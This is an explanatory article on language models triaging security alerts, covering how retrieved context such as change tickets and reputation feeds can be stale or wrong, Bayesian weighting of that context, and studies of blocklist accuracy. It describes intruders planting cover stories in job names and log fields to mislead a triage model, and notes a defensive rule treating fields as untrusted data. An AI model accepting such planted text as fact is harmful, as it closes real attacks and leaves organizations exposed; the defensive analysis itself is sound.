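# When language models trust retrieved context over the logs in security alert triage

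## How alerts are enriched, and how the added context can contradict the logs

In security alert triage, someone decides whether to close each warning from an organization's security software as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Companies have begun to give this work to large language models, which read each alert along with background they look up on the accounts, machines and addresses in it. This background often explains an event that looks odd on its own, but it can also be outdated or wrong. A model that relies on it over the logs may close an alert that belongs to a real attack.

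Analysts triage alerts in a security operations center (SOC). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier 1 analysts take the first look, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts handle forensics and hunt for threats that no rule caught. Their central tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM), which the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) describes as collecting, aggregating and correlating log data. Detection rules run over those logs, and when a rule matches, it produces an alert that records the time, the rule's name, and the accounts, hosts or addresses involved. Hardly any alerts indicate an attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were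 linked to a true attack.

Many of the others are what Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. An administrator who resets forty passwords after a phishing drill leaves much the same log entries as an intruder who resets forty passwords. An analyst cannot tell the two apart from the alert alone and has to find out whose account it is, what the machine is for and whether anyone had planned the work.

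### From alert to verdict

Most of the work between an alert and a decision is looking things up. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, placed researchers in a university SOC as entry-level analysts to learn the job, then built a language-model agent for the routine part of it. In one trace, the alert reported that encrypted traffic between a source address and an outside host matched the signature of a known backdoor. The agent pulled the network logs for the connection and looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that collects results from dozens of antivirus engines. It then queried a second log store to match the source address to an internal one, used the logs of the server that assigns internal addresses (DHCP) to identify the device, and found the device's owner in the staff directory. Finally, it reported that the machine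 was probably compromised and recommended containing it. Handling eight real tickets took a total of 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent.

The model in such an agent gets data through tool calls. It writes a request that names a tool and its arguments, ordinary software runs the request, and the result is added to the prompt as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is simpler. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a retriever selecting documents relevant to a question and supplying them to the language model, which should then ground its answer in them. A triage system can use either or both. In every case, log lines, tickets and reputation scores reach the model as text in one prompt, and unless someone has labeled them, the model can distinguish a recorded event from an opinion only by form and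 wording.

Deployments differ in how much depends on the model's verdict, meaning its decision to close the alert as benign or escalate it to an analyst. At the university, a human reviews the agent's draft. Microsoft offers an agent with more authority, which starts automatically on supported alert types, resolves false alarms, and leaves true positives open for an analyst, with a written explanation in both cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a basic setup that sends the model an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context from tables that link people, devices and services. An answer of "benign" at a confidence of 0.7 or more then closes the alert. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. A wrongful closure, meaning the closing of an alert that belongs to a real attack, can therefore go unnoticed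 until the damage shows. An unnecessary escalation at least reaches an analyst who can recognize the mistake.

### Raw evidence and enrichment

The prompt contains both raw evidence and enrichment. Raw evidence is events such as logins, processes and network connections, as the systems logged them and before anyone interpreted them. Enrichment is what other sources add to help explain those events, such as a reputation score, an asset note or a change ticket (the record in which a company approves planned work on its systems). *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a triage system made of several cooperating agents, gives those agents separate tools for the two. One tool returns raw logs, and others return a user's attributes or a description of the machine.

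Stored records can mix observed data with added context. A login record in Wei and colleagues' dataset includes the geographic location of the client's address, which no server observes directly and which comes from a lookup table. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format for security events, stores such additions in an enrichment object inside the event. Documentation from Tenzir, a security data company, lists the object's fields as the attribute, its value, the added data, the provider, and the time the enrichment data was created. The format recommends the creation time but does not require it, so a valid enrichment may have no date.

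A system records a log line more or less as the event happens, although logs can arrive late or go missing, and intruders sometimes delete them. Someone produces the enrichment at another time, often to answer a different question, and a lookup later attaches it to the alert. Either step can introduce errors that aren't visible in the text the model reads.

In a constructed example, the raw evidence shows that a backup account signed in from a new address on 3 June and copied 40 GB to an outside host. The triage agent then retrieves a change ticket and a reputation lookup as enrichment. The ticket approves a backup migration, but its window closed on 12 May and it names a different destination. The lookup, which is ninety days old, rates the outside host as clean.

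The ticket, as written, does not account for what the log shows. The approval had lapsed 22 days before the transfer and was for a different destination. The reputation result describes the host as it was in early March, and neither document explains the new sign-in address. It is easy to overlook these gaps and conclude that a backup account moved a large amount of data to a clean destination as part of an approved migration. Theft can look like a backup because both copy a lot of data somewhere else, and Canale's simulated environment includes nightly backups among its benign look-alikes for attacks. The gaps don't prove an attack, since the migration may have slipped by three weeks and changed target without anyone updating the ticket.

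### Five ways enrichment goes wrong

- The enrichment is stale: it was true when someone wrote it and no longer holds, like a "clean" result for a host that an attacker took over last month.
- It is about the wrong entity. In the university trace, none of VirusTotal's 95 engines flagged the destination's IP address, while 17 of 95 flagged the domain behind it, so a lookup on the address alone would have come back clean.
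- It is true but outside its scope, like a ticket that approves a copy to one destination when the data went to another.
- It is empty because a query failed. The ticket system times out, the agent receives a blank list, and "no related incidents" goes into the explanation.
- An attacker wrote it. An intruder names a job "approved backup migration", and the model reads the name as a reason for the transfer.

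Stale context and scope errors need different fixes. A new lookup on the outside host would replace the ninety-day-old result, but refreshing a ticket for one destination won't make it cover another. The ticket in the backup case has both problems, an expired window and the wrong target. Ming and colleagues give an example of a scope error from outside security. The question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or rode transit in 2009, but the passage gives the shares for 2015, which don't answer the question even if they are correct.

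A model can mistake a failed query for a finding even when nothing in the retrieved material is false. Tsegai and colleagues, whose benchmark has agents search a live SIEM, keep the error message when the server rejects a query and separately record a successful search with no matches as an empty result. If an agent's software returns the same blank for both, the model cannot distinguish them. Even a successful empty search covers only what the agent searched for, so finding no ticket under one account name does not rule out a ticket under another.

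Attacker-written text complicates the distinction between raw evidence and enrichment, because much of it is inside the logs. Intruders can plant a cover story in job names, command lines and file names, and Canale tests stories planted in fields like these. A log entry is raw evidence that a job had a certain name at a certain hour, but it doesn't establish whether the name describes the job honestly. Canale's prompt therefore tells the model to treat every field as untrusted data.

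### What kind of conflict this is

Research on language models has terms for such cases, developed mostly in work on question answering. A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two sources of information available to a model. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) restates the usual division into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In the paper's example, a model trained before the final of the 2026 football World Cup has learned that Argentina are the champions, then reads in a prompt that Spain beat them. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of material in the same prompt contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is within what the model learned, and it shows when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

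The contradiction between the backup ticket and the transfer log is mainly an inter-context conflict, because both are in the prompt and the model could not have learned from training what one company's backup account did on 3 June. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same reasoning to classify a similar case, a clash between an agent's stored memories and its written procedures, as a special form of inter-context conflict.

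Training still affects the case. A model has probably learned that backup accounts routinely move large volumes of data, which favors the ticket. An intra-memory conflict could also play a part, if the same alert got one verdict when the prompt asked whether the transfer was routine and another when it asked about data theft. Both would affect how the model weighs the ticket against the log, but neither gives it information about what happened.

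This affects which experiments apply to triage. When context contradicts a model's memory, preferring the context is a reasonable default. Fouilhé and colleagues observe that developers usually want this because facts change after training, though they also want models to resist false information planted in a prompt. The backup alert has no such default, because the log and the ticket are both context.

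The contradiction is also not obvious. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit conflicts, which a direct comparison reveals, from implicit ones, which take at least two steps of reasoning across the evidence. Of the 960 temporal conflicts in its dataset, where claims hold at different times, 93.5% are implicit. The backup ticket resembles those, since it doesn't state that no transfer took place on 3 June. The model has to compare the end of the window in the ticket with the date of the transfer in the log, work out that the approval had lapsed, and conclude that the ticket does not cover this copy. It also has to compare the destinations. An explicit conflict, such as an asset note reading "this server has no outside connections" next to a log of an outside connection, would be much easier to catch.

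### Why faithfulness cannot settle it

A common way to judge RAG systems is context faithfulness, the degree to which the supplied material supports an answer, whether or not that material is true. The measure detects claims that appear in none of the retrieved documents, but it was not designed to detect documents that are themselves wrong. In one task from Ming and colleagues' benchmark, the model receives a fabricated passage about the magnetic properties of wood, a question about why a tree branch floats, and an instruction to use only the information provided. The benchmark counts "wood is magnetic" as the correct answer, which is a sensible way to test whether a model uses its context but rewards a false statement.

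Suppose a model closes the backup alert with this explanation: "This transfer was the approved backup migration, and the destination has a clean reputation." The first half matches the ticket on a loose reading but contradicts the log, which records a different destination and a date outside the approved window. A strict checker might catch this by comparing the details. But the explanation could easily be rewritten to pass even a strict check, by saying only that a change ticket approves a backup migration, the account is a backup account, and a reputation lookup returned "clean". The prompt fully supports each of these statements, but they omit the conflicting destination and date, and they don't justify closing the alert.

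Other evaluations draw the same distinction. *Orbit AI* (2026), which tests tool-using agents on company questions, notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect, and that one containing the expected answer can also contain unsupported claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which is about geography, distinguishes faithfulness to the supplied context from correctness about the world.

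Yang and colleagues measured both faithfulness and correctness. They define faithfulness as the proportion of a response's claims that the given evidence supports. On conflicts involving misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 89.9% for faithfulness but answered correctly 38.6% of the time. GPT-5 scored lower for faithfulness, at 83.2%, but answered correctly far more often, at 61.5%. The questions were not about security alerts and both models are now old, so the figures don't show how well triage agents perform today. But the same gap can arise in triage, because a prompt that contains both a true statement and its contradiction supports an answer based on either one.

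Ming and colleagues include a task with contradictory documents. In one item, two passages give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*, and the model is supposed to answer "conflict" when the passages disagree. A triage agent that detected the conflict between the backup ticket and the log would have done something useful, but it would still have to close the alert or escalate it. To close it based on the ticket, the agent would need some reason to think the ticket is more accurate about 3 June than the log, and a faithfulness score can't provide one.

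## When trusting the context is a mistake

A triage agent is often right to close an alert when a change ticket explains it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the exceptions companies write into their detection rules, cites counts from a SOC that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of those alerts, and another 27% were attack attempts that compromised nothing. Analysts who reviewed alerts from *ADR* (2026), a system that monitors AI agents in companies, labeled 17% of them true but harmless, mostly because internal security testers had caused them. An agent that disregarded context would escalate all of these alerts.

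Relying on context is therefore not a mistake in itself. Over-trust means giving a source more weight than its reliability warrants, given the other evidence. Recognizing it requires a standard for how much weight is warranted, which Bayes' rule provides.

### How much weight a note deserves

The rule works with odds, the probability that an alert is an attack divided by the probability that it is benign. The prior odds reflect how often alerts of this kind turn out to be attacks. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the alert is an attack than if it is benign:

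posterior odds of attack = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the logs × likelihood ratio of the context, given the logs

Weighing the context "given the logs" prevents double counting. If the ratio for the logs already allows for backup accounts moving a lot of data, an asset note saying that this is a backup account adds almost nothing. Weighing the context this way also means that a ticket's value depends on how well its dates and destination match the logged transfer.

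In the constructed example of the backup account, the approval had lapsed three weeks before the transfer. All the numbers in the calculations about this example are illustrative. If 2% of alerts like this one are attacks, and the logged pattern is 50 times as probable in an attack as in a benign case, the odds of an attack rise from 2:98 to about 1.02:1, a probability of 51%. If an approval note turns up in 2% of attacks and 40% of benign cases, its likelihood ratio is 0.05, and finding one lowers the probability to about 5%.

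That result assumes the note applies to this transfer. Suppose there is a 50% chance it doesn't, and that a note that doesn't apply appears 40% of the time, with or without an attack. The note then appears in 21% of attacks (half of 2% plus half of 40%) and still in 40% of benign cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.525, and the probability of attack is about 35%.

| Evidence considered | Multiplier | Odds of attack | Probability |
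|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | 0.020 | 2% |
| Logs | 50 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Logs and a note that certainly applies | 0.05 | 0.051 | 5% |
| Logs and a note with a 50% chance of not applying | 0.525 | 0.536 | 35% |

The right verdict also depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a needless escalation. If it is ten times as bad, closing an alert with attack probability p has an expected loss of 10p, and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9%. The model should close the alert if the note certainly applies, and escalate it if there is a 50% chance that the note doesn't apply. A model that closes the alert in the second case is over-trusting the note. A chance of just over 5% that the note doesn't apply is enough to change the verdict. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, and the model should escalate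 the alert even if the note certainly applies.

If an applicable note has a likelihood ratio L and the chance that it doesn't apply is q, the combined ratio is q + (1 − q)L, which can never fall below q. So if there is a 50% chance that a note doesn't apply, it can at most halve the odds of attack, however firm its wording.

The prior has to describe this type of alert, because the figure for a whole queue can be far lower. If the prior were the 0.01% measured at one large SOC, a log ratio of 50 would raise the probability to only 0.5%, and the backup alert would close without any note. When intrusions are rare enough, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, a base-rate problem that *The Exclusion Ratchet* traces to the security researcher Axelsson.

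*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applies similar reasoning to conflicts between retrieved context and a model's memory, and its argument against fixed rules also applies to triage. A rule such as "follow the ticket" has one average score on tickets that apply and another on tickets that don't, so its overall score varies linearly with the share of tickets that apply. Someone who knows that share can switch to another rule when it would score higher, and so does at least as well as with any fixed rule at every share, and better at some. Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods on questions whose context they could make right or wrong, and none did well with both right and wrong context.

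They also prove that the size of a disagreement doesn't indicate which side is right if it is equally large in both cases. One method they tested, AdaCAD, pushes the answer further toward the context when the context changes the model's predictions more. When the context was wrong, the push averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. Similarly, a ticket and a log can disagree as much when the ticket has expired as when the log's timestamp is faulty. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about each source, such as when someone last updated the ticket or whether a second log recorded the same transfer.

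### Copied feeds and empty searches

Triage agents often consult several reputation feeds, and agreement among them looks like confirmation. Suppose four feeds rate the outside host as clean, and each independent clean rating halves the odds of attack. If the four ratings are independent, they lower the probability of attack for the backup alert from 51% to 6%, which is below the threshold for closing it. If all four feeds copy one list, they count as one rating, and the probability falls only to 34%.

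Partial copying falls in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites the standard result that k sources whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Four feeds with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent feeds, which would leave the backup alert at about 25%.

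Some security products share sources. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, identifies 11 antivirus products that used BitDefender's engine to some degree, and lists licensing, common ownership and copying among the causes of correlated results. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found that some scanners of web addresses were too highly correlated to count as independent. The labeling tool *ClarAVy* (2025) therefore gives related products a single vote when they agree. A triage model that reads "clean in four feeds" doesn't make this adjustment unless someone builds it in.

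Strong models can adjust for dependence between reports if they are told how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and disclosed this dependence. In one condition, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702, while Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning turned off, weighted them as 2.64. When the three reports were exact copies, and so worth only one report, Haiku still weighted them as 2.9.

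In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had models read news reports about invented people. Replacing one false report with three identical reprints from different outlets raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. A note explaining that the reprints came from a single wire story made no significant difference to either small model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note. Feeds that republish one list under several vendors' names resemble the reprints from different outlets, but the experiment didn't test security data.

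Empty searches can lead to a different mistake. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, an agent starts with only one alert and has to search for all other evidence, and some searches will return nothing. The strength of an empty result as evidence depends on d, the probability that the search would have found the activity if it had taken place. The search comes back empty with probability 1 − d if the activity took place and, leaving aside false matches, with probability 1 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio of an empty result is 1 − d.

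How much an empty search result lowers the odds that the activity happened depends on d, the chance that the search would have found the activity if it had happened. An empty result cuts the odds to a tenth of their earlier value if d is 90%, but only to 70% of it if d is 30%. A query that never ran has a d of 0, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst can estimate d by multiplying the chance that the query ran properly, the chance that the system recorded the activity and kept the record, and the chance that the search terms covered it. If those chances are 95%, 80% and 70%, d is about 53%.

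For simplicity, suppose every attack of this kind makes other machines contact the same outside host, and the agent searches for those machines. An empty result lowers the probability that the backup alert is an attack from 51% to 32%, still well above the threshold. Even if d were 90%, the probability would be just over 9%, barely enough to escalate the alert. If only a share s of attacks involved other machines, the ratio would be 1 − sd, and an empty result would lower the probability by less.

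A missing ticket slightly favors an attack. With the earlier figures, 98% of attacks and 60% of benign cases have no approval note, so a complete search that finds none raises the probability of an attack from 51% to 62.5%. If the ticket system times out, the agent should stay at 51%.

### Why models might over-trust context

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured over-trust against a Bayesian standard. Small models received multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy r. If the source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by log(3r/(1 − r)), which is zero at 25% accuracy and negative below that. Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved toward the hint even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. As the stated accuracy rose from 5%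 to 95%, the shift in log-odds should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. The general formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no weight to a source that is right half the time when there are only two possible verdicts, as in triage.

Why models would favor a note over a log is less clear. Two explanations are plausible, and both are still hypotheses.

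One reason models trust a note over the logs is that the note states its conclusion, while a model has to infer one from the logs. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) suggests the same reason for models following a text over an image. The best evidence comes from *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which models were told about a biased coin through either its rate of heads or a list of its tosses. The study measured how closely a model's estimate followed the information, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters scored 0.5 to 1.0 with a stated rate, but only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32 with a list of 64 tosses. Qwen3-8B scored 0.96 with the list after it wrote out a count of the heads, which suggests that it had not been inferring the rate from the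 tosses before.

The same paper also has evidence against a general preference for statements. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model, gave an estimate that followed the list at 0.97 without counting aloud. Li and colleagues then added new tosses to test how firmly models held their estimates, and found that a summary of the counts could carry more or less weight than the list, depending on the model and the question. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list, and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both about correctly. If this hypothesis holds in triage, it should hold mainly for smaller models and for models that answer without reasoning. But logs are messier than coin tosses, so even a strong model may miss the inference.

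The other explanation is that training rewards answers grounded in the supplied text. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that improves how well models support their answers with citations. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that such training has mainly rewarded correct answers under the given context. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that RAG is built by default on the assumption that retrieved evidence will help.

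Training can make a model more likely to trust context over its memory. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained five models on pairs of answers in which the preferred one followed the context. On questions like those used in training, the share of decisive answers that followed false context over memory rose from 36%–59% to 94%–98%. On a different test, the smallest model gained only about nine points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions barely changed the behavior. They also found that an internal direction controlling the choice between context and memory existed before their training began.

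Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They presented 18 models with false statements such as "London is the capital of France". Models with instruction training tended to accept them less often than models without it, and larger models less often than smaller ones. Statements phrased as commands or appeals to authority persuaded models more than average, which is a concern when a ticket reads "approved by the infrastructure team".

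The training hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model would follow the ticket over the log. These experiments set context against memory, but when the log and the ticket are both in the prompt, a model trained to follow its prompt could follow the log just as readily. Adding a sentence next to the ticket that spells out the log's implication, such as "this copy took place 22 days after the approval expired", could help separate the two explanations. The ticket should lose much of its advantage if models favor notes because notes contain conclusions, but the added sentence should make little difference if they favor notes only because of training on supplied text.

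### When nobody knows the likelihoods

One objection to the Bayesian standard is that a SOC doesn't know the numbers it requires. The SOC can use closed cases to estimate how often a type of alert turns out to be an attack, but it would have only a handful of incidents from which to estimate how often attacks come with an approval note. A calculation with invented inputs could also make a guess look rigorous.

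The direction of the correction is right even when the estimates are rough. In the formula q + (1 − q)L, any increase in q brings the ratio closer to 1 as long as L is below 1, so doubt about whether a reassuring note applies always raises the probability of attack. Rough estimates can also be good enough for the size of the correction. If q is anywhere from 20% to 80% and L anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the backup alert has a probability of attack between 18% and 46%, and it is escalated in every case.

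This reply assumes that an inapplicable note is weaker evidence of innocence than an applicable one. That holds even for an expired ticket for a migration that slipped by three weeks, though the ticket still favors the benign explanation somewhat. If an intruder wrote the note to resemble an approval, its presence may even favor an attack, and the correction should be larger. Doubt about the note also raises the probability of an attack without necessarily changing the verdict. With a prior of 0.2% instead of 2%, a 50% doubt raises the probability from 0.5% to 5%, and the alert closes either way. A SOC that wants to use the standard therefore needs a rough prior for each type of alert and a rough estimate of how often its tickets, asset notes and reputation results fail to apply.

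## How often enrichment is stale or wrong in practice

Field measurements can supply some of those rough estimates, mainly for reputation data. They cover the records a triage agent consults, but finding out how much weight a language model gives to a wrong entry requires experiments on models.

The direction of an error matters as much as its frequency. A wrong or outdated "malicious" label causes needless escalations, while a premature or outdated "clean" result makes wrongful closures more likely. A blocklist contains only suspected attackers, so a "clean" result often just means that the lookup found no entry.

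### Attackers missing from the feeds

Threat-intelligence feeds list addresses, domains and file hashes (short fingerprints of files) that someone has linked to attacks. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues gathered data from 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They sorted the address feeds into six categories, such as scanning, password guessing and malware distribution. The feeds overlapped little. In the scanning category, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed, compared with 88% for password guessing and over 97% in each of the other four categories.

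Low overlap could mean that each feed covers a small part of a large population of attackers, or that many entries are wrong. To measure coverage directly, Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that host no services. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet. The scanning feeds together contained only 1.7% of the scanners that the telescope detected. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of its addresses in a day, the feeds contained around 10%.

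A later paper, *Can Public IP Blocklists Explain Internet Radiation?* by Cossaro, Ravalico and colleagues, checked 50 public blocklists against four telescopes in Europe and South America and found much higher coverage.

| | Li and colleagues | Cossaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–March 2018 | July–September 2024 |
| Addresses in the telescopes | over 16 million | about 10,000 |
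| Feeds or blocklists | 9 | 50 |
| Scanning addresses counted | 20.7 million | about 253,000 |
| Share found on any list | 1.7% | 71% |

The lists may have improved in six years, but the two studies also counted different scanners. Cossaro and colleagues filtered out stray traffic and addresses that sent only a few packets, which removed about 95% of the addresses they saw. The rest were the most active scanners, which blocklists are most likely to catch. The addresses the lists missed changed quickly and probably belonged to compromised devices and servers.

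This coverage is an estimate of d, the chance that a search finds activity that took place. Suppose that the outside host in the backup example, if it belonged to an attacker, were as likely to be listed as one of these scanners. Ignoring false listings, a lookup that found no entry would lower the probability of attack from 51% to about 50% if coverage were 1.7%, and to about 23% if it were 71%. Both probabilities are well above the 9% threshold for closing the alert. Coverage could well be lower for a host like this one than for scanners, since outsiders have less to notice about a server that quietly receives stolen files.

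Expensive feeds have gaps too. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors in a market where the top providers charge about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but in data from 2013 to 2018, their indicators for those groups overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. The researchers treated each indicator as valid for 360 days, a generous assumption that should have overstated the overlap. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor added it about a month after the other.

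Two feeds that share 4% of their entries could each contribute many correct ones, so this low overlap doesn't show that paid feeds add little coverage, although *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites it as a sign that they do. The study did not buy any paid feeds, but it estimated that the research leading vendors publish for free adds 29.6 percentage points of coverage. If most of each vendor's entries are correct, each is missing nearly everything the other has found, so in triage a clean lookup from either one is weak evidence that an indicator is harmless.

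Customers of paid threat intelligence may not notice the gaps in its coverage. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used it, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, between August and December 2019. The interviewees cared less about failing to detect attackers than about saving analysts' time, and preferred small, curated feeds to large, noisy ones. That preference makes sense when a human has to read every match, but poor coverage would be a bigger problem for an automated agent that treats a missing entry as a sign of safety.

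A threat's absence from public feeds also isn't a good reason to doubt a report about it. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that compiles threat reports from social media. Two experienced security engineers reviewed a sample and found unsupported indicators in 4.0% of the reports on threats absent from public feeds, compared with 3.6% of the reports that overlapped with the feeds. Their review assessed the quality of the reports and doesn't prove that every address in them was malicious.

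Many attackers do end up on blocklists, but late. In the 2018 data, the typical scanning feed added an address one to three days after the telescope first saw it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Cossaro and colleagues found in 2024 that about 5% of scanners appeared on a blocklist one to five days after the telescopes had seen them. Coverage can be worse for a new kind of attack. *Helping hands*, published in 2022, examined a blocklist from a threat-sharing community that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Triage usually happens soon after the event, when these delays make a lookup most likely to come back clean.

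### Entries that are wrong or outlast the threat

Li and colleagues looked for addresses that clearly didn't belong in a feed, because there is no complete list of malicious addresses to check every entry against. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 contained addresses of websites that stayed among the most popular throughout the study, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. In 13 feeds, more than 1% of the new addresses were unroutable, meaning internet traffic couldn't reach them when they entered the feed. One of these was a paid spam feed with 78.7% unroutable addresses, which its provider may have included on purpose, since some spam lists cover whole ranges that criminals own. These checks catch only obvious mistakes, so a feed could pass them and still wrongly list many ordinary addresses as malicious.

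Cossaro and colleagues had a list of 12,725 addresses belonging to known benign scanners, such as academic projects and Censys, a company that catalogs devices on the internet. About 27% of these addresses were on at least one blocklist. The entries may be accurate as records of scanning, but an agent that concludes from them that the scanners are hostile will escalate alerts needlessly.

A blocklist entry can also be correct when it is added and later point to the wrong person. Internet providers often reassign addresses from one customer to another, and many customers can share one address at the same time. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) looked for both situations on 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. To find shared addresses, they messaged BitTorrent users and checked whether several replied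 from the same address. To find reassigned addresses, they used connection logs from small measurement devices, most of them on customers' premises, and selected the address ranges in which a device's address changed at least once a day on average.

About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one from a frequently reassigned range. Each kind made up just over 1% of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists. These figures are low estimates, because the method misses shared addresses without several BitTorrent users and reassigned ranges without a measurement device. A listing could affect up to 78 users for up to 44 days, which was also the length of the longer of the two collection periods, so some listings may have lasted longer.

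Blocklists remove reassigned addresses faster than others. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), which presents the same research, reports that 77% of reassigned addresses disappeared within two days, compared with 42% of all listed addresses. But in ranges where addresses change daily, even a two-day listing can outlast the offender's use of the address, making an alert about the next customer look worse than it should. The opposite error is also possible, because an attacker who gets an address with no bad history starts with a clean reputation.

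Some threat feeds only announce newly seen attackers and leave users to decide when an entry expires. With a 30-day search window, a host reported 40 days ago appears clean even if the attacker still controls it. A 90-day window would catch that host but would also return more addresses that now belong to someone else. Expiry periods also vary among feeds that set their own. In the data from Li and colleagues, one feed kept entries for 90 days and another for 30. A third kept over 99% of its entries for the entire study, while a fourth removed most of its entries in less than six days.

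Li and colleagues also had 2016 data from most of the same feeds. In three malware feeds, over 40% of the 2018 entries had also been listed in 2016. Some attackers' servers may last that long, but the feeds might also have kept entries that nobody had checked. A model can't distinguish these cases from the word "malicious" alone. It would also need the date when someone last observed the attack and the feed's policy for removing old entries.

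Detection rules have a similar maintenance problem. YARA rules describe text and byte patterns that identify malicious files, and security teams copy them from public repositories. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) assessed 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. The rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 for static quality and had almost no syntax errors. But some produced hundreds of false positives, and repositories kept copying ineffective rules along with good ones. Ten authors accounted for 80% of rule adoption, so finding a rule in several repositories is poor evidence that several people have independently tested it.

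### Antivirus verdicts that change

The verdict on a file hash can change even though the file's contents don't. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a malware dataset from files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They retrieved a report on each file within 24 hours of its submission and another at least 90 days later. They found 6,315 files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a scan 30 or more days after submission.

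Each of these files would have produced a clean lookup on its first day, which is the error that leads to wrongly closed alerts. We can't use the count to estimate how common such files are, because Joyce and colleagues collected as many of them as possible for a separate test set but filled the rest of the dataset to fixed weekly quotas. They describe complete evasion as rare. About half of the files that initially evaded every product were 32-bit Windows programs, and 805 were PDF documents.

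The researchers labeled a file benign only if it had no detections on a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, a stricter rule than a typical lookup applies. A triage agent that accepts "0 of 70 engines" for a file that appeared this morning uses a much lower standard. The agent can't wait a month to decide, but it can check the date of first submission. Even the stricter rule depends on antivirus products, so malware that all of them continued to miss would have entered the dataset as benign.

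Verdicts also change from malicious to benign. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset of Android apps spanning more than a decade, tracks changes in both directions and warns that labels quickly become obsolete. A new scan can therefore correct an old false alarm as well as a premature clean result. It can also introduce a new error, because vendors constantly update their engines and a verdict sometimes flips for a day, then reverts.

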